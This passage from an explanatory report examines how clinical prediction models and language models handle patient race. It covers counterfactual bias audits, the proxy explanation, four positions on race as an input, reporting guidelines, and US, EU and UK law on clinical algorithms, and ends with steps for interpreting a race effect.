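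To find out whether a model infers social facts from race, researchers have to vary race and those facts together. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave ten models children's emergency cases and added details such as race, insurance status or housing situation, but only one at a time. The study therefore can't show whether the effect of race shrinks once insurance is known. Although the researchers told the models to ignore such details, one model still changed its answer 16% of the time. After they trained it further on triage cases, the figure fell to 5%.

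Tessler and colleagues came closer to testing the proxy explanation by combining race with homelessness. Models recommended mental health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for patients described as homeless than for patients with no label, and 9.1 points less often for patients described as Black and homeless. Adding "Black" to "homeless" therefore made a difference of only about 1.4 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. This would support the proxy explanation if "Black" alone had a much larger effect in the same cases.

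More clinical detail does seem to reduce the effect of social labels. Tessler and colleagues found smaller differences when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information. In a pilot test, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain score, and the models often copied it. Two of the four did so every time, and differences between racial groups almost vanished. That doesn't show that the models had become fairer at rating pain, because they were copying the patient's rating instead of making their own.

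The pain study offers a little evidence against the proxy explanation. A name associated with Black Americans should also suggest social circumstances, yet names had a slightly weaker effect than stated race. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have made models respond more cautiously when a text mentions race explicitly. They did not test this, and the effects of names and stated race were both tiny.

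None of these studies reports whether the effect of race shrinks when the case also states income, insurance or comorbidity. The ChatGPT Health test varied both race and barriers to care but found no clear effect of race.

A fairly simple test could check whether a model uses race as a proxy for missing information. Suppose the model recommends admission in 40% of cases when the patient is described as White and in 46% of the same cases when the patient is described as Black. Researchers could then add the same income, insurance and medical history to both versions. If the gap fell from six points to one, the model had probably been using race as a proxy for those facts. A third set of cases, with irrelevant details of the same length, would show whether any extra text narrowed the gap as much.

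## Guidance, law and the positions on race as a model input

Hospitals can delete a patient's race from a note before giving the note to a language model, and developers of ordinary clinical models can similarly drop the race column from their data. Most people who have argued about whether to do so take one of four positions: remove race, keep it where it improves decisions, replace it with measurements of the underlying causes, or use it only to check for errors.

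### Four positions

The case for removing race starts with the harm that race terms have already done to patients. In a 2026 brief published by the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF), the Digital Medicine Society calls race-based algorithms "a widespread but hidden problem". A "long tail" of lesser-known formulas remains in record software, laboratory reference ranges and departmental protocols. Clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control some of these formulas, so nobody is responsible for all of them. The Digital Medicine Society wants California's health systems to list the race-based tools they use, assess the harm each one does, and help create a statewide body to coordinate their removal.

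Supporters of removing race as an input can point to the kidney patients who waited longer for a transplant, the vaginal birth calculator that ranked women equally well without race, and the small gains from including race in ordinary screening.

But the data may still contain information about race after developers delete the race column. Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, describes work by Gichoya and colleagues in which deep learning models identified patients' self-reported race from medical images, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.99. Developers can also adjust the other inputs until racial groups look alike, or train a model on a version of the data that obscures race. Were and colleagues warn that both methods can discard clinical information and make predictions less accurate. They add that dropping race alone can make a model less fair when race is correlated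 with important unrecorded influences.

Those who favor keeping race as an input rely on Manski's argument that an extra predictor cannot worsen the best available decision. Their strongest evidence is the cancer model in which race compensated for unreliable family histories. *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* (2026), a review, lists two papers that recommend race-conscious algorithms in countries where health differs by race. Were and colleagues, however, would include race only if it can make the model fairer and the developers clearly understand what it represents in their data. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, offers hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to retain it. These conditions put the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right because the race label is so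 often in doubt.

The third option is to measure the factors that race stands in for. The "race-aware" approach of Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues is one example, and Were and colleagues say developers should always ask whether social data could supplement or replace race. They cite a model of hospital deaths that predicted better for Black patients once it included factors such as income, wealth, language and education. The smaller racial gaps in the fuller datasets also support this option, as does cystatin C, which largely removed the kidney formula's error for Black patients. A measured cause is more likely than race to mean the same thing when a model is used in another city, and doctors can sometimes act on it.

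Most hospitals don't have social data such as income. County averages barely improved predictions, and badly recorded social variables can add noise. If a hospital drops race now and plans to add income later, its model will have neither in the meantime.

The developers of PREVENT and the 2021 kidney equation took the fourth position in practice. They left race out of their formulas, and researchers then used recorded race to test them. No patient's result depends on race, but researchers can still detect errors that affect one group, as they did with the commercial algorithm that predicted costs. The data for these checks may not always be available. Ahmed notes that the National Inpatient Sample, a US database representing more than 33 million hospital stays a year, stopped including race with its 2023 release.

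An audit can also find unequal error rates in a model whose risk estimates are all correct. For example, a model of the invented disease that depended only on income could use everyone's income to flag the people with a 20% risk. Its risk estimates would be exactly right for both groups, but its error rates would differ greatly between them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20% | 60% |
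| Sensitivity | 33% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 18% | 57% |

The model misses more of group A's cases because most of them occur among people with good incomes and a 10% risk. It would also fail the "four-fifths rule", a screening test from US employment law that some researchers apply to clinical models. The rule flags a model when one group's rate of favourable predictions is less than about 0.80 times or more than 1.25 times another's. Here the ratio is one-third. Ahmed therefore treats calibration within each group as a question of safety and the distribution of errors and benefits between groups as a question of equity, each needing its own test and remedy.

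These positions are more compatible than they seem in the debate, because a developer can leave race out of a formula, collect better social data and still audit by race. They conflict when a formula clearly underestimates one racial group's risk and no better variable than race is available. The simplest correction is then to raise that group's predictions, which puts race back into the formula.

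### What professional guidance asks for

The National Academies report on race and ethnicity in biomedical research, first released in October 2024, recommends that researchers justify their use of race at each stage of a study and explain where the data came from. It also recommends that they identify the social, economic or environmental factors race might be a proxy for, and measure the relevant ones. Under its recommendations, anyone who develops a clinical algorithm or device should report how well it performs across racial and ethnic groups.

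Three other documents cover how to report or judge prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a model. Authors have to describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups, state whether they assessed the outcome consistently across groups, and report performance in key subgroups. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge a model's quality and risk of bias. Its questions include whether the researchers defined and measured predictors and outcomes the same way for everyone, which should help readers notice when doctors miss an illness more often in one group. MINIMAR (2020) is a shorter list of the minimum information to publish about a medical AI model, including the make-up of its training data.

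STANDING Together, published in late 2024 after consultation with more than 350 people from 58 countries, makes 29 recommendations about health datasets. Under these recommendations, those who compile the data should document which groups are present or missing and how they assigned patients to categories, and those who use the data should identify in advance the groups that a model might harm.

| Document | Race or ethnicity | Social variables |
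|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Justify its use, and report performance by group | Measure those that race might stand in for |
| TRIPOD+AI | Report key sociodemographic groups | Covered by the same wording, but none is compulsory |
| PROBAST+AI | Check that measurement was consistent for everyone | No required list |
| MINIMAR | Report the make-up of the training data | Report socioeconomic status |
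| STANDING Together | Document groups and categories | Document other relevant attributes too |

None of the five deals only with race, although the National Academies' advice on testing algorithms names only racial and ethnic groups. MINIMAR is the most explicit about socioeconomic status, but as a description of the patients rather than a model input. Only the National Academies ask researchers to measure what race might represent. A developer whose records lack income data can follow TRIPOD+AI by listing this as a limitation, so better reporting alone won't fill the gaps in health records.

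### US law on clinical algorithms

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* (2026) explains that the term covers automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions, so it includes both neural networks and paper flow charts. It also includes tools that insurers use to decide whether to approve treatment.

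Hospitals, insurers and other bodies covered by the rule must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination from these tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. Since May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure race or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule does not ban race as an input. Some organisations had feared it might obstruct their efforts to reduce health disparities.

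This duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, so it would not have covered the cost algorithm, which had no race variable. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The other provisions remain in force, according to a June 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026). A change in July 2026 may matter more for race. The Department of Health and Human Services announced the end of "disparate-impact liability" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (HHS, 2026). Those regulations had prohibited policies with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains. The change took effect immediately, and the department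 did not invite public comment beforehand.

The new rule changes the Title VI regulations but not the rule on decision support tools. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how far the department will now pursue unintended effects. Bias like that of the cost algorithm, which harmed Black patients without anyone having to intend it, will probably be harder to challenge than a race term in a formula, which is a deliberate use of race.

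Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about their predictive tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Since January 2025, developers of this software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, including its intended use, training data and validation. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of demographic data and social determinants of health among them, so a hospital could check whether a readmission score used race or social data.

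This requirement remains in force in early December 2026 but ends on 28 December. ONC, the office that certifies health software, withdrew it in a rule called HTI-5, which also removed developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule.

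Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the disclosures. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software, not doctors treating patients. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. ONC removed them anyway, though it scaled back other parts of the proposal, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of 34.

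The objection about hospital staff is strong because Section 1557 still requires hospitals to look for tools that use race. After 28 December they will have to get that information from the vendor, and Nonalgorithmic advises writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts. Runquist supplies sample clauses. A large hospital system can probably insist on them, but a small clinic may lack the bargaining power. Many tools built into health records also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as their only federal safeguard.

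### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on developers. It treats emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must use sufficiently representative data and check the data for biases that could endanger health or lead to discrimination. The Act also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough, subject to strict safeguards. This is close to the audit-only position, but it helps little where hospitals don't record ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until no later than December 2027 for triage systems and August 2028 for medical devices.

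Britain has no equivalent statute, and its guidance treats each formula separately. In 2021 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for England, stopped recommending an ethnicity adjustment for kidney function. It still recommends QRISK3, which includes ethnicity, for estimating cardiovascular risk. An independent review of equity in medical devices, published in 2024, recommended that AI developers be open about the diversity, completeness and accuracy of their data.

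### What to do when a race effect appears

A race effect may be a coefficient, a shift in predictions or a gap in error rates. The following steps can help a developer or a reader of a published study interpret it. The example is the Boston model of hospital admission from Licoppe and colleagues.

1. Name the causal question, or say that there isn't one. Ahmed describes a neural network trained on 4,046 spinal surgery patients in which White race appeared as a "protective factor" against infection. That phrase suggests that being White prevents infections, which the model could not show. In Boston, one could ask whether race changes the model's predictions, whether doctors treat equally sick patients differently, or whether Black patients arrive less ill. The experiment answered only whether race changes the predictions.

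2. List the missing variables. For each one, say whether it is a confounder or a mediator, and which way its absence would push the result. In Boston, if White patients had more chronic illness than their triage data revealed, leaving it out would make White race appear to raise the chance of admission.

3. Check the label and the data quality in each group. The label was a hospital's decision, not a patient's need. Data cleaning removed 48,876 of 425,087 visits, including all those with missing values, and the researchers reduced 33 race and ethnicity entries to five groups by keeping the first word of each. A developer should count the exclusions by group and check whether the broad categories hide differences.

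4. Compare models with and without race. Fit both models from scratch instead of setting the race coefficient to zero in a finished formula. Besides the AUC, report calibration and errors at the decision threshold for each group, with confidence intervals.

5. Run a sensitivity analysis. The hospital admitted 43.4% of White patients and 28.6% of Black patients. If the model with race matched these rates, the published shifts imply that the model without race predicted about 41.5% and 31.7%. The hospital then admitted White patients 1.05 times as often as predicted and Black patients 0.90 times as often. The ratio between these figures is about 1.16, which gives an E-value of 1.6. A missing variable that multiplied the chance of admission by 1.6, and was 1.6 times as common among White patients, could produce the whole difference. Serious chronic illness might be that unequal.

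6. Test the effect in a fuller dataset. For admissions, this would include insurance, earlier diagnoses, and deaths and return visits after discharge. If the effect of race shrank once the model included earlier diagnoses, race had probably been a proxy for some of them.

7. Word the claim to match the evidence. Lucas and colleagues, whose study Ahmed reviews, found that the errors of four models differed between racial groups among 112,077 patients who had colorectal cancer surgery. They warned that social conditions, hospitals or surgeons might explain the differences, and concluded only that the models may perform unequally if doctors use them to direct care.

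A careless summary of the Boston result might read:

> Being Black reduces a patient's need for hospital admission by 3.1%.

This invented sentence treats race as a cause and an admission decision as a medical need. It also turns percentage points into a percentage, and an average shift in predictions into a fact about every Black patient. Licoppe and colleagues are more careful, but they too go beyond their data when they conclude from the shifts that there is a "crucial need to address underlying social factors". Their models contained no social factors, so the experiment could not show that these caused the shifts. A better version would be:

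At one Boston hospital, adding recorded race to a model based on triage data lowered Black patients' predicted probability of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The model learned from the hospital's past admission decisions and had no data on income, insurance or medical history. The result does not show whether Black patients had less need for admission or were less likely to be admitted when they needed it.
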